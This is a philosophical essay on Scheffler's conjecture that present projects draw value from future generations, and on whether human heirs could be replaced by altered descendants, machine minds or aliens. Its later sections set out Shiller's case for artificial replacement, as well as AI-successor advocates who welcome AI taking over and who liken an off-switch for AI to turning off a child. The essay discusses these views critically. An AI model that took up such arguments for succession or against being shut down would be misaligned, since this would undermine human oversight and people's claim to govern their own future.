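Philosophers disagree about whether books and paintings need a future audience to be worth making. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, thought that making a marvellous painting could satisfy an artist even if nobody would be there to admire it after the thirty days. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt on a desert island that the sea will swallow soon after his death, before any explorer can find it. Frankfurt might still enjoy thinking through his reply to Scheffler, but Altshuler suspects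 that most people in his position would not do the hard work of writing it out, since they could value philosophy without seeing a reason to produce more of it.

But the island takes away every reader, not just future ones. Altshuler sees this and suggests that a writer needs continuing approval, because work that pleases only her contemporaries may be following a fashion. That is true of some writers but not of Alice, a sculptor in one of Timmerman's examples, who accepts a commission to carve a large piece of ice for a single evening. It will melt by dawn, nobody is allowed to photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it as much as she expected, so it is hard to say what her work has lost. Timmerman grants that reasonable people may disagree, since Alice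 also belongs to a tradition of sculpture that will now end, but she was not carving the ice to prolong that tradition.

Simone de Beauvoir gave a more general reason why any project might need other people. On Altshuler's account, her early work began from the worry that every project seems pointless once it is complete, because the person who completed it has to start on something else. She answered that a finished project is a starting point for others, who are free to build on it or ignore it. An engineer, for example, builds a bridge in the hope that people will cross it. Those people can be the engineer's contemporaries, so Beauvoir's argument does not at first require anyone to be born later. But their projects also end and need others to take them up, so the argument eventually requires people who live later, and others after them.

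In James's novel, even pleasures that seem complete in themselves fade. The government opens "national porn shops" to keep people interested in sex, and the narrator, an Oxford don, can hardly tell pleasure in books, wine and music from pain. Scheffler doesn't insist on the details but thinks they may contain a truth. People think of good food and good novels as parts of a good life, and they may think of a life as part of a long chain of lives. If the chain breaks, nobody can be sure what a good life would be, or that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* would offer the same rewards.

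James may well be right about the mood of such a world, but grief can take away a person's ability to enjoy something without making it less worth enjoying. If a widow cannot enjoy her dinner in the month after the funeral, that does not show that the dinner's value depended on her husband. To show that a pleasure depends on later people in the way a cure does, one would have to say what they contribute to it. The suggestion about chains of lives is too vague to explain what later people contribute to the pleasure of a glass of wine.

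Scheffler himself lists exceptions. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship would keep much of its importance, though friends who had lost interest in everything else might have less to share. People would still care about humanity's survival even though they knew it would not happen. Games are an odder exception. A Monopoly player who wants to put a hotel on her square has no reason to stop wanting it when she hears that humanity will die out, because the hotel never mattered outside the game. She might still stop playing if she had liked games because they gave her a rest from things that did matter.

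### Lost confidence and lost value

Scheffler distinguishes three claims. The *attitudinal* claim is that many things would matter less to people if they stopped believing in a collective afterlife. The *evaluative* claim is that those things are in fact valuable only if there is one. The *justificatory* claim is that people have good reason to care about them only if there is one. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. People in the infertile world might lose confidence in their activities and be wrong to, so a doctor who told them that their despair was an illness would not be contradicting the conjecture.

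He connects them with a story about a drug. Suppose people have stopped caring about their work because humanity is about to end, and a powerful being offers to make them care again. It could restore humanity's future, along with a justified belief in it, or it could give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity will go on. Hardly anyone would think these equally good. People who took the drug would care about cancer research again, but they would be mistaken. So those who lose confidence must think the worth of their work depends on whether later people will exist, not on whether anyone believes they will.

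Scheffler acknowledges that the story reveals what the despairing think without showing that they are right. He considers it implausible that cancer research or the defence of a particular community would keep its value if humanity were about to end. He is undecided about scholarship. A historian who gave up a study of Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or might have discovered that the study was worth doing only as part of a continuing human history.

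Susan Wolf, another of the commentators, thinks the historian should carry on. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that the news would be disorienting at first, but that people would have no good reason not to "snap out of it" in time. They could still strive to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". This is convincing about helping each other, since a neighbour with a broken leg needs help whether or not she will have descendants. The argument holds only partly for wisdom and beauty. Scholars who want to understand something for themselves would still have their reason to work, but those who want to contribute to a body of knowledge that later scholars will extend would lose theirs.

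Timmerman goes further, arguing that a person's life need not be worse at all. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a certain total value, then learns that humanity is infertile, so her research will add less to that total than she thought. She is compensated if she can take up new projects that raise the total to at least what she first expected. Timmerman thinks most people could do this if they had many years left and the world were still as populous as it is today. He gives four considerations in support.

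- Most people do not work mainly for the benefit of the unborn. The commonest jobs in every income bracket serve people who are already alive.
- Bad news creates useful work. A despairing population would need therapists, and advisers who could help people to change careers. More couples would adopt.
- People could stop making sacrifices for posterity. They could fly where they liked and use up resources that they now have a duty to save.
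- Enough misery already exists to occupy anyone. A researcher who gave her time or her income to the fight against extreme poverty might save hundreds of lives, while a colleague would probably have filled her place in the laboratory.

The last consideration is easily the best of the four, and it does not depend on any detail of the infertility story. The first is weaker than it looks, because a person can spend her working week on the living and still find the point of her life in her children, her church or her country. Timmerman concedes that people may care most about projects that take up little of their time. He also concedes that opportunities would dwindle with the population and might be very scarce for the last few survivors.

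People can have reason to regret a loss even when they are fully compensated for it. Timmerman imagines a family who study art for years to prepare for a visit to the Louvre, which burns down the night before they arrive. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than the one they had planned. They may still be sorry about the Louvre, because they had arranged much of their lives around it. Similarly, people who had given up jobs and money to have children could reasonably grieve in an infertile world, even if their lives went well. He thinks there is also an impersonal reason for regret. Suppose we had firm grounds to expect that happy creatures would fill a distant planet, then learned that a black hole would destroy it first. Indifference would be the wrong response, even though no existing person would be worse off.

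A new project can make up for the loss of an old one in a person's life without giving the old one its point back. A Visingsö forester who learned in 1840 that there would be no more births might have stopped planting and become an excellent nurse. His life might have gone better as a result, but planting would still have lost its point, so he would have been right to stop.

### The Ponzi objection

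Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's book in Boston Review, fears that the value of human life would be like a Ponzi scheme if each generation had to get it from the next. The organiser of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. That money earns no return, so the scheme can pay out only while new people keep joining.

Johnston starts from Scheffler's remark that we need humanity to have a future if the idea that things matter is to keep a secure place in our thinking. Taken literally, this requires only that people exist later, and Johnston doubts that anyone could be content with so little. He finds the prospect of humanity surviving as rival mafia families fighting across the galaxy, or as docile food for aliens, at least as demoralising as extinction. If later people are to give present efforts a point, it seems that their own lives must have some value.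 The requirement then becomes stronger, that people can lead lives of value only if some later people do.

The stronger demand implies that no human life has value, because humanity will end at some time. The last people have no successors, so their lives have no value. The generation before them is succeeded only by lives without value, so its lives have none either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. The weaker demand implies this only for the last generation, because every earlier one has a future, however short. Scheffler could therefore avoid the problem by relying on the weaker demand, but he would then have to accept that a future as alien food is good enough.

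Simple arithmetic shows a better way out. Let *s* be the value that a generation's lives have whatever happens later, and let *d* be the share of the next generation's value that a generation gains by having successors. The value of a generation's lives is then *s* + *d* × the value of the next generation's lives, and for the last generation it is just *s*. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the structure.

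| Generation | Value if *s* = 0 and *d* = 0.5 | Value if *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The last | 0 | 0.4 |
| One before the last | 0 | 0.6 |
| Two before the last | 0 | 0.7 |
| Three before the last | 0 | 0.75 |
| Very many before the last | 0 | close to 0.8 |

If *s* is zero, dependence is complete and every generation gets nothing, however high *d* is, because there is no value to share. If *s* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5, the last generation has 0.4. The one before it has 0.4 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.6, and the one before that has 0.4 plus half of 0.6, which is 0.7. Going further back, the values rise towards 0.8 but never pass it. About half the value of an early generation's lives then comes from the people who live later, and no generation's value falls to zero, because each contributes something of its own.

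So the objection defeats full dependence but not partial dependence, even when that dependence is large. Scheffler's conjecture needs only partial dependence, because it is about many activities and has exceptions. In some more sweeping sentences, such as the one about the very idea that things matter, he comes closer to claiming full dependence, and Johnston is right to resist those claims.

The addition in this model assumes that *s* survives when there are no later people. Under Johnston's stronger demand, whatever a generation has of its own counts for nothing unless there are later lives of value. The last generation then gets zero even if *s* is 0.4, and so does every generation before it, as before. Answering the objection therefore requires goods whose value does not depend on later people. Johnston thinks life is full of them. He lists eating, conversation, making love, music, playing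 games and being helpful to those in distress, and says that the joy people take in such things is a proper response to a value that is already there. Scheffler's own exceptions, relief from pain and friendship, are enough to show that there are such goods. The objection would remain only for someone who accepted the darkest reading of James's novel, on which every pleasure stops being worthwhile as well as enjoyable.

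An endless human future would remove the contradiction in full dependence, and Johnston allows that his stronger demand is consistent with lives of value if humanity goes on for ever. But with *s* at zero and *d* at 0.5, each generation would need twice the value of the one before it, and nothing in the endless line of successors would explain where any of this value came from.

Partial dependence also helps with a puzzle that both writers take from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. Nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. He is funny because the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler thinks he might have a point if it were due shortly after his own death. The puzzle is why the date should matter so much. Scheffler suspects that people do not know how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.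 But they may not be confused, because in the model the end takes much less value from the present generation when it is far off. If the present generation were the last, its value would be 0.4 instead of nearly 0.8. If ten more generations were to follow, the shortfall from 0.8 would be less than 0.0004.

Our need for successors is a poor basis for concern about the distant future. Johnston notes that a person's own reasons for wanting humanity to continue may be satisfied by a few more generations, and that terrible global warming after that would not affect those reasons. Concern for people in the year 5000 has to rest on something else, such as benevolence.

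Nagel replies to the argument about a million years that if nothing we do now will matter then, nothing that happens then matters now. This would answer Alvy as the film presents him, but not the Ponzi objection, which doesn't jump straight to the distant future. Each generation in Johnston's chain looks only to its children, so the objection proceeds one generation at a time. Nagel's doubt that mattering in a million years would save our concerns from absurdity is more relevant here. If a life contains nothing worth having, adding more such lives after it will not supply what is missing.

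Brooke Alan Trisel, who has written on human extinction and the value of our efforts, argues that people who call everything futile because humanity will end have often adopted permanence as the test of success without noticing. A surgeon who set out to mend a child's heart and did so has succeeded, and the heat death of the universe does not change that. This is a good answer to someone who demands that everything last forever, but it is less useful to someone whose aim itself lies in the future. The Swedish crown already had a long future in its plan when it planted trees for ships it would need more than a century later.

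### Needing later people and caring about them more

Scheffler also concludes that, in certain respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He infers this from the fact that an end to births would cause a crisis, while the prospect that everyone now alive will be dead before very long does not. This conclusion has attracted more criticism than the conjecture.

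Johnston objects that what makes it possible to care about things need not matter more than the things themselves. Without the Big Bang nobody would care about anything, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to a father than his daughter does. Scheffler anticipated a version of this objection and replied with the example of a mineral missing from people's diet. The deficiency might cause people to lose confidence in what they do, but they would not see it as a reason for losing confidence. By contrast, they would see the end of humanity as a reason to value their activities less, and they also care about humanity's survival for its own sake. This reply shows that later people are more than a background condition for caring about things, but not that they matter more than those things.

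Hiller finds a mistake in the comparison itself. Everyone now alive dies in both the ordinary world and the infertile world, but in the infertile world nobody replaces them. The catastrophe there is therefore the loss of present *and* future people together. Hiller's example is a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The value of her situation is 110 with all the fruit, 100 with only the oranges, and 0 with no fruit, because she dies. Losing the apples lowers that value by 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100, but that doesn't make oranges ten times as valuable as apples. If she had lost the oranges first, the apples would have seemed more valuable.

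A fair comparison would have to include a world in which people now alive live indefinitely and nobody new is born. Hiller suspects that many people would prefer that world to the actual one. Whether or not Hiller is right, the reactions that Scheffler describes cannot settle the matter, because none of them is a response to that choice.

Altshuler reaches a similar verdict in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, arguing that death leaves so many of our projects intact because we chose them knowing that we would die. A person who expects to live a few decades takes up work that others can continue, and does not set out to record the death of every star. Beings who had always thought themselves immortal might have projects on that scale, and might well be devastated to learn that they would die. People expect their own deaths but not the end of humanity, so it is unsurprising that they have planned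 only for their own deaths.

Scheffler offers a more direct test, a choice between dying sooner while humanity goes on and living longer as the only person on Earth. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner, but he admits that this is mainly because a solitary life would contain almost nothing of value to him. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a variant that removes the loneliness, in which humanity lasts exactly as long as you do and you reach a ripe old age. Johnston proposes a harsher test, in which your own people make up half of humanity and have become infertile. If they perish at once, the other half will restore the population and humanity will last for several more generations. Saving them means giving up those generations. Johnston admits that he does not know what he would choose.

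Wolf and Frankfurt also deny that this shows people to be less selfish than they seem. If I need later people to exist for my own life to have a point, then I want them to exist partly for my own sake. Scheffler largely accepts this. He says he has found a dependence we had overlooked more than a hidden altruism, and in later work he counts this dependence as only one of four reasons for caring about future generations.

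A project can depend on people who live later for its point even if the person doing it cares more about people alive now. A forester planting oaks on Visingsö would naturally have loved his own children far more than any sailor of 1975, but his work still depended on those sailors for its point.

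## Whether the heirs must be human

When the Swedish crown planted oaks for a later navy, it took for granted that the sailors would be human. Scheffler makes the same assumption. His cancer researchers and historians expect human successors, and his afterlife conjecture is about the end of *humanity*. But a project usually needs something more specific from its heirs than that they be human. A history book needs readers, and a craft needs apprentices. If other beings could read the book or learn the craft, present work might keep its point without human heirs.

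### Scheffler's four reasons

Scheffler, in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a book of 2018, looks for reasons to care about later generations that do not depend on a duty to promote the good. He starts from what people already value and asks what those attachments commit them to. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a review of the book, set out the four kinds of reason he finds:

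- Reasons of *interest*. Since many activities get part of their value from later people, those who pursue them have a stake in there being later generations.
- Reasons of *love*. People would mourn humanity itself, and not only their own interrupted projects.
- Reasons of *valuation*. Nobody can value a thing without caring whether it lasts. If humanity disappeared, works of art, traditions and human relationships would eventually disappear too, and nobody would create new things of value.
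- Reasons of *reciprocity*. Later people depend on us for the conditions they will live in. We depend on them because their existence supports the value of much that we do, and because the news that they were about to vanish would distress us.

Scheffler acknowledges that it is not entirely clear how the four reasons fit together. Meijers and Wolters suspect that love is the basic one, since people would hardly invest in projects that outlive them unless they already cared what happened afterwards. They also doubt that the reasons are very strong. Someone could list non-moral reasons for people in rich countries to fight global poverty, but these would look trivial beside the badness and wrongness of poverty itself. Still, a reason can be weaker than a duty and give an act its point.

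In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2025) fears that a sense of moral obligation may not be strong or reliable enough to make people deal with climate change and nuclear proliferation. He hopes that their other reasons for caring about their successors will make up the difference, though the goal is still the survival of humanity. He traces these other reasons to an underappreciated "historicist sensibility", a tendency to see ourselves as part of a history.

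In the 2018 book, he explains that he speaks of *generations*, and not just of future people, because he has in mind a succession of groups, "each produced causally, in the familiar way, by the one preceding it". He says it matters to us that this succession continues, and it would not be enough for some human beings to exist at some later date. He does not mean anyone's own family line, and he rejects as reductionist the idea that our successors are simply our biological descendants. But the succession he describes is still one of human parents and children.

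### Three heirs and the four reasons

Three kinds of heir can help us see how much of this depends on being human. *Altered descendants* descend from people alive today, but genetic and mechanical changes have made them very unlike us. *Machine minds* learned from human books, music and conversation, and continue to use them after the last human has died. *Newcomers* are intelligent beings that evolve on Earth, or reach it, long after humans have gone, and owe nothing to them.

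Whether heirs must feel anything and whether humans must be able to understand them are separate questions, so suppose that all three kinds are conscious and that a patient human could follow their thoughts. The table shows how far each of Scheffler's reasons would then apply to them.

| | Altered descendants | Machine minds | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Mostly | For some projects | Hardly at all |
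| Love | Yes, on most accounts | Only indirectly | No |
| Valuation | Mostly | Yes for works and ideas, less for relationships | Not for anything we now value |
| Reciprocity | Yes | As far as interest does | No |
| Familiar causal chain | Yes, with some strain | No | No |

Reasons of interest depend on what a project needs. John Danaher, discussing Scheffler for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, suggests that later people can give our lives meaning only if they share some of our values, aspirations and needs, and do not live in abject misery. They need not live exactly as we do. Altered descendants could easily meet these conditions. If they cannot get cancer, they will not need a cancer researcher's work, but they will already have what she was working towards.

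The philosopher R. Jay Wallace points out a limit to this in a 2020 paper in the journal *Inquiry*. Human limitations shape nearly all meaningful human activities, in the arts and sciences as well as in sport. If those limitations changed too much, the activities might seem to lose their value. A marathon would be a strange event among beings who never tire, and someone who had spent her life building a running club could not regard them as its next members.

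Whether machine minds could be heirs depends on the project. A mathematician or a scholar of Bulgarian military history could have readers among them, perhaps better ones than she has now. Research into childhood leukaemia would be of no use to them. Brewing falls in between, because machines could preserve every recipe but could carry on the craft only if they had some reason to care how beer tastes.

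How the machines came to inherit the world also matters. Sven Nyholm's *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die* uses "anti-meaning" for the negative counterpart of meaning in life, and connects it with the deaths and suffering of people who live after us. If the machines took over by killing everyone, the engineers who trained them would have more to regret than the failure of their project.

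Newcomers might dig up a library and enjoy it, much as hikers came to enjoy the crown's oaks, but hardly anyone could reasonably write a book for them. A warning sign on buried nuclear waste is an exception, because people might design it for readers they know nothing about. They would do so out of ordinary concern for whoever might get hurt, which does not depend on needing successors.

Whether *love* of humanity extends to an heir depends on what people love. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whom Scheffler quotes with approval, had a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for the continuation of human life. He wanted there to be animals descended from members of his own species, not just animals of some general type. Altered descendants would satisfy this preference however odd they became, but machine minds never could.

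Wallace thinks we love something richer than that, namely humanity as a species that has historically sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. Altered descendants who still sang, quarrelled and told stories would be part of humanity in this sense. This would be much less clear if they had forgotten all of that. Machine minds would preserve many of the meanings but not the species that sustained them. Someone who loved a village choir would be glad to hear strangers singing its repertoire after the last member had died, but she would still have lost the choir. People who lived beside machines for decades might come to love them too, but this would be a new attachment.

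On Scheffler's account of *valuation*, the end of humanity would bring two losses: existing things of value would perish, and no new ones would appear. Machine minds could prevent much of the first loss by performing our music, extending our mathematics and arguing about our novels. Friendships between humans would be gone, although the machines might have their own. Newcomers could make up only for the second loss, by creating things of value that have nothing to do with us. Meijers and Wolters explain that this counts for little in Scheffler's theory because he denies that something's intrinsic value is by itself a reason to create more of it, and he thinks people are attached to what they value now, not to whatever might exist one day.

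*Reciprocity* requires dependence in both directions. Machine minds would depend on us for their existence and education, and we would depend on them to the extent that they gave our projects a point. Newcomers might suffer from the state we left the planet in, but we would need nothing from them.

If Meijers and Wolters are right that love is fundamental, the entries for machine minds may be too generous. People would then care about music because it belongs to the humanity they love, and would care far less about music without humanity. Many people's affection for their national anthem does work like this. But a mathematician usually comes to care about prime numbers without first forming a view about her species, and she could be pleased that something will go on proving theorems about them.

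None of this makes the newcomers' lives worthless. Most people would be sorry to learn that happy creatures on a distant planet would never exist, as in Timmerman's example. Anyone who can feel that way has at least a weak reason to leave the newcomers a clean planet. This reason is benevolence, which Scheffler meant his four reasons to supplement, and it does not depend on species.

### An unfamiliar causal link

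Machine minds fail the causal chain completely but do better on the four reasons behind it, so the chain may require more than those reasons can justify. Lawrence Crocker (2021) argues this in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* He accepts that all four reasons are genuine, but thinks they are tied less closely to human generations, and even to humans, than Scheffler believes.

Some of Crocker's cases involve humans who lack the familiar links between generations. For example, scientists might clone people from Egyptian mummies, or from the very early human bones found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. These people would be born long after the rest of their generation. Crocker sees no reason to deny them the love people have for their own kind, and that seems right.

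Other cases separate human descent from human culture. In one, aliens kidnap the residents of Kathmandu or Calgary and raise their children to know nothing about Earth. These people could go on having children in the ordinary way for many generations. Crocker thinks we would wish them well and perhaps love them, and might want to send them parcels. But he thinks interest, valuation and reciprocity would give us no reason to care about them, since they would share none of our projects or aspirations.

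The opposite case is set in the infertile world of P. D. James's novel, when the youngest people are in their seventies. Curious aliens crash-land on Earth, with no hope of seeing their own kind again, and start to absorb human culture. Soon they are debating with the old people whether Hamlet was really mad, and one is helping a man add to his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the last humans might still regret the end of their species, but much less than if their culture were ending too.

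The cases show that human descent is not enough to satisfy three of the four reasons, and that it may not be necessary for them either. But the heirs may still need some link to us. The shipwrecked aliens learn from living people, who can reply and correct them. If they had landed a million years later and deciphered *Hamlet* from a damaged copy, the last humans would have had far less to look forward to. The cases therefore support replacing Scheffler's chain of births with a chain of teaching, which usually follows descent but need not.

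Crocker also considers an artificial intelligence that preserves and extends part of human culture. He thinks our attitude to it would depend almost entirely on whether we believed artificial consciousness was possible. He expects defenders of Scheffler to complain that science fiction has no place in a discussion of the real world and its probable futures, and he concedes that the complaint is partly fair. The complaint is weaker now than it was in 2021, at least for machines trained on human writing.

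### Humanity as something to preserve

All of this concerns what *we* get from having successors. Someone might think humanity should continue even if nobody's projects depended on it. In a 2017 paper on the survival of humanity, which Wallace discusses, Johann Frick argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake and not as a means. People who think the loss of a language or an animal species is bad in itself already accept the same kind of claim about other things.

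If Frick is right, replacing humans with something better would still involve a loss. A museum that burned a Vermeer to make room for two finer paintings would still have destroyed something it had reason to keep. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general attitude of this sort, which he called conservatism. He thought it reasonable to favor existing valuable things over more valuable things that could replace them.

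This argument faces two difficulties if it is used to show that the heirs must be human. First, Frick does not describe the bearer of the value in purely biological terms. According to Wallace, he includes in it "our sense of history, cultural traditions, relationships between parents and children, etc.", and machine minds might have at least the first two of these. The second difficulty is more serious. If the value lies in humanity's existence, a small number of humans would be enough to preserve it, just as a few thousand pandas are enough to preserve the panda. Frick's view therefore gives us a reason to make sure that humans survive, but it does not follow that humans must inherit the world, or that a world run by other minds would lack a point.

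Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans more directly in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. Critics often compare this preference to racism because it favors a group for no further reason. Williams replied that racists rarely treat skin color as a reason on its own, and usually back it up with false beliefs about character or intelligence. By contrast, "It's a human being" does serve as a reason on its own, and people act on it every day when they rescue strangers. The preference also doesn't assume that humans matter to the universe. Williams thought that the universe has no point of view from which anything is important or unimportant, and therefore none from which preferring humans could be a mistake.

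Williams then imagined aliens who are wise, kind and well informed, and who have concluded that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A person persuaded by their moral reasoning might feel bound to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?"

This is a powerful answer to anyone who calls loyalty to humans irrational. But what loyalty requires is clearest when people are under attack, as they are in this story, and much less clear when no one is harmed and the only question is who will exist in five hundred years. Loyalty to one group is also compatible with seeing value in benefits to others. A woman may favor her own children without thinking that money left to a stranger's children is wasted. Williams gives us good grounds to resist the aliens, but not to think that anything we do would be pointless if only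 non-humans benefited.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, comes close to taking the side of Williams's aliens. His argument has five premises, although he does not number them:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for friendship.
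2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the ailments and vices that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If we can make the lives of later generations much better without giving up much ourselves, we should, even when our choice alters who those later people are.
4. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support artificial lives that are much better.
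5. Humanity could end in relative comfort, with each generation smaller than the one before it and with artificial offspring to keep the last people company.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He rules out force and suicide, and does not say that anyone should be barred from having children. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or only the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

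Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it to a more widely accepted principle, that we should not enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Continuing to heat the planet would be wrong, even if the people who suffered from it would never have been born if we had chosen otherwise. Since our acts largely determine who will exist, we can seldom make any particular future person better or worse off, but we can bring about a better-off or a worse-off group. He argues that if we must avoid choosing the worse-off group, we have a similar reason to choose the better-off one.

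He then answers three objections:

- Human imperfection may give lives depth. Shiller replies that we could design imperfections into artificial lives too, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our present share of misery were exactly the right amount.
- Medicine may perfect human beings. He thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.
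- Humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more diverse, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

If a few small communities are compatible with the spirit of his proposal, as he says in his last reply, then extinction is not essential to it, and Frick and defenders of endangered species have little left to object to. His remaining claim is that most resources should go to artificial creatures because their lives would be better.

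Shiller lists the objections he expects from sceptics. They can deny that anyone could create artificial minds, or that anyone could know they had done so. He calls this very reasonable, especially the second claim. They can also hold that something in us is irreplaceable, or that we owe little to future generations, though he considers the latter view extreme. He also allows that readers may treat the argument as a reductio of its own assumptions.

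The fifth premise deserves more suspicion than Shiller gives it. He judges the harm of extinction mainly by how the last people would feel, and he points out that they need not be lonely. But if Scheffler is right, the end of humanity makes many activities pointless long before the last person dies, which is a loss to everyone who pursues them. The size of that loss depends on how far the artificial heirs could take over those activities. It might be close to zero for mathematics, but it could be very large for people who have organised their lives around their families or their church, and the principle in the third premise would then no longer apply. Timmerman would reply that many of them could find other projects just as good. Even so, if a plan requires most of humanity to be compensated for what it has lost, the harm it does is not obviously small.

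Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like attachment to one's sex or race. Williams rejected this comparison, and Shiller does not answer Williams's point that being human counts as a reason in its own right. But Shiller does not need to answer it to show that a world of happy artificial creatures would be worth something. If his first two premises are true, a person could do a great deal of good by working for such a world, whether or not she *ought* to prefer it to a human one.

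### Advocates of AI successors

Shiller wrote about creatures that might exist by the end of the century. Some people who work with AI now defend similar conclusions about systems they expect much sooner. David A. Price called them the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the idea of AI succession is gaining momentum.

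Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market-research firm, has written a series of essays on what he calls a worthy successor, a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. He most wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He often compares life to a flame and humanity to one of the torches that have carried it. Chin and colleagues say he opposes tormenting humans but is open to replacing them.

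Because the successor must be "worthy", Faggella does not welcome just any machine that defeats us, and he could oppose building one that felt nothing. The best reply is that an heir's value does not by itself give it a right to take over. Being a better person than I am does not entitle a stranger to my house, even if she would make better use of it. Faggella could answer that nobody owns the future, but the people alive when the successor takes charge still have a claim to run their own affairs, and they might not share his preference. If he is right about the successor's qualities, his argument supports the narrower claim that its future would have value.

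Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, relies on a comparison with parents. In the extract from Price's essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

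He may well be right about DNA, but hardly any philosophers who care about human survival rest their case on it. Scheffler rejects the purely biological view of our successors, and Wallace and Frick both include culture in what they want to preserve. Only Bennett's preference is strictly about descent, and he admitted that it was unprincipled. Comparing AIs to children also works against Sutton's answer. Parents hope their children will outlive them and can accept being surpassed, but they don't have to accept being murdered. The comparison gives us a reason to hope that AIs will look after us, as children look after their aging parents.

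In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued separately that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no single authority or shared view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Even if each step is correct, this is a forecast and doesn't settle whether to welcome the outcome. Others draw the opposite lesson from much the same reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, counts seven chains of argument from six speakers in which AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species, and classes them all as pessimistic.

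### What people say when asked

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what most people would think about the end of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed people's views in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Of the 183 Americans in their first sample, 78% said human extinction would be bad. Participants also felt strongly that it needed to be prevented.

The main experiments used a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first difference (between no catastrophe and 80% dying) or the second (between 80% and everyone dying) was greater. Anyone who chose the second found extinction *uniquely* bad, much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

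The researchers varied the story for some groups. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth they told participants that this future would be extremely good. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. The students received only two of the versions. The figures are the percentages of participants who gave the expected ranking.

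| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and overlook what would be lost later. The sterilisation version, in which nobody is killed, supports this in Britain, where it doubled the proportion of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The rise in the American sample was smaller and not statistically significant. Sterilisation is also the version closest to Schell's thought experiment and to Shiller's peaceful extinction. Even in this version, most participants did not find the end of the species uniquely bad.

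In the version in the last row, participants also read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", so extinction meant losing the humans, the culture and the happiness together. Someone who cared only about the culture could have given the same answer as someone who cared only about the species. The experiment therefore cannot show that people want a good future more than a human one, though the last row might suggest it.

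More recent research confirms that people care about extinction but offers little evidence about heirs. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority that deserved far more resources. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%.

Surveys about AI come closer to the question of replacement, but they still approach it indirectly:

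- In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 1,509 American adults said how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". Some 21% were extremely concerned, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not concerned at all.
- The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and a majority did not support building human-level systems until someone could prove them safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on AI risk.
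- In SCIMEP's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Some 59% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 66% that it would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits.

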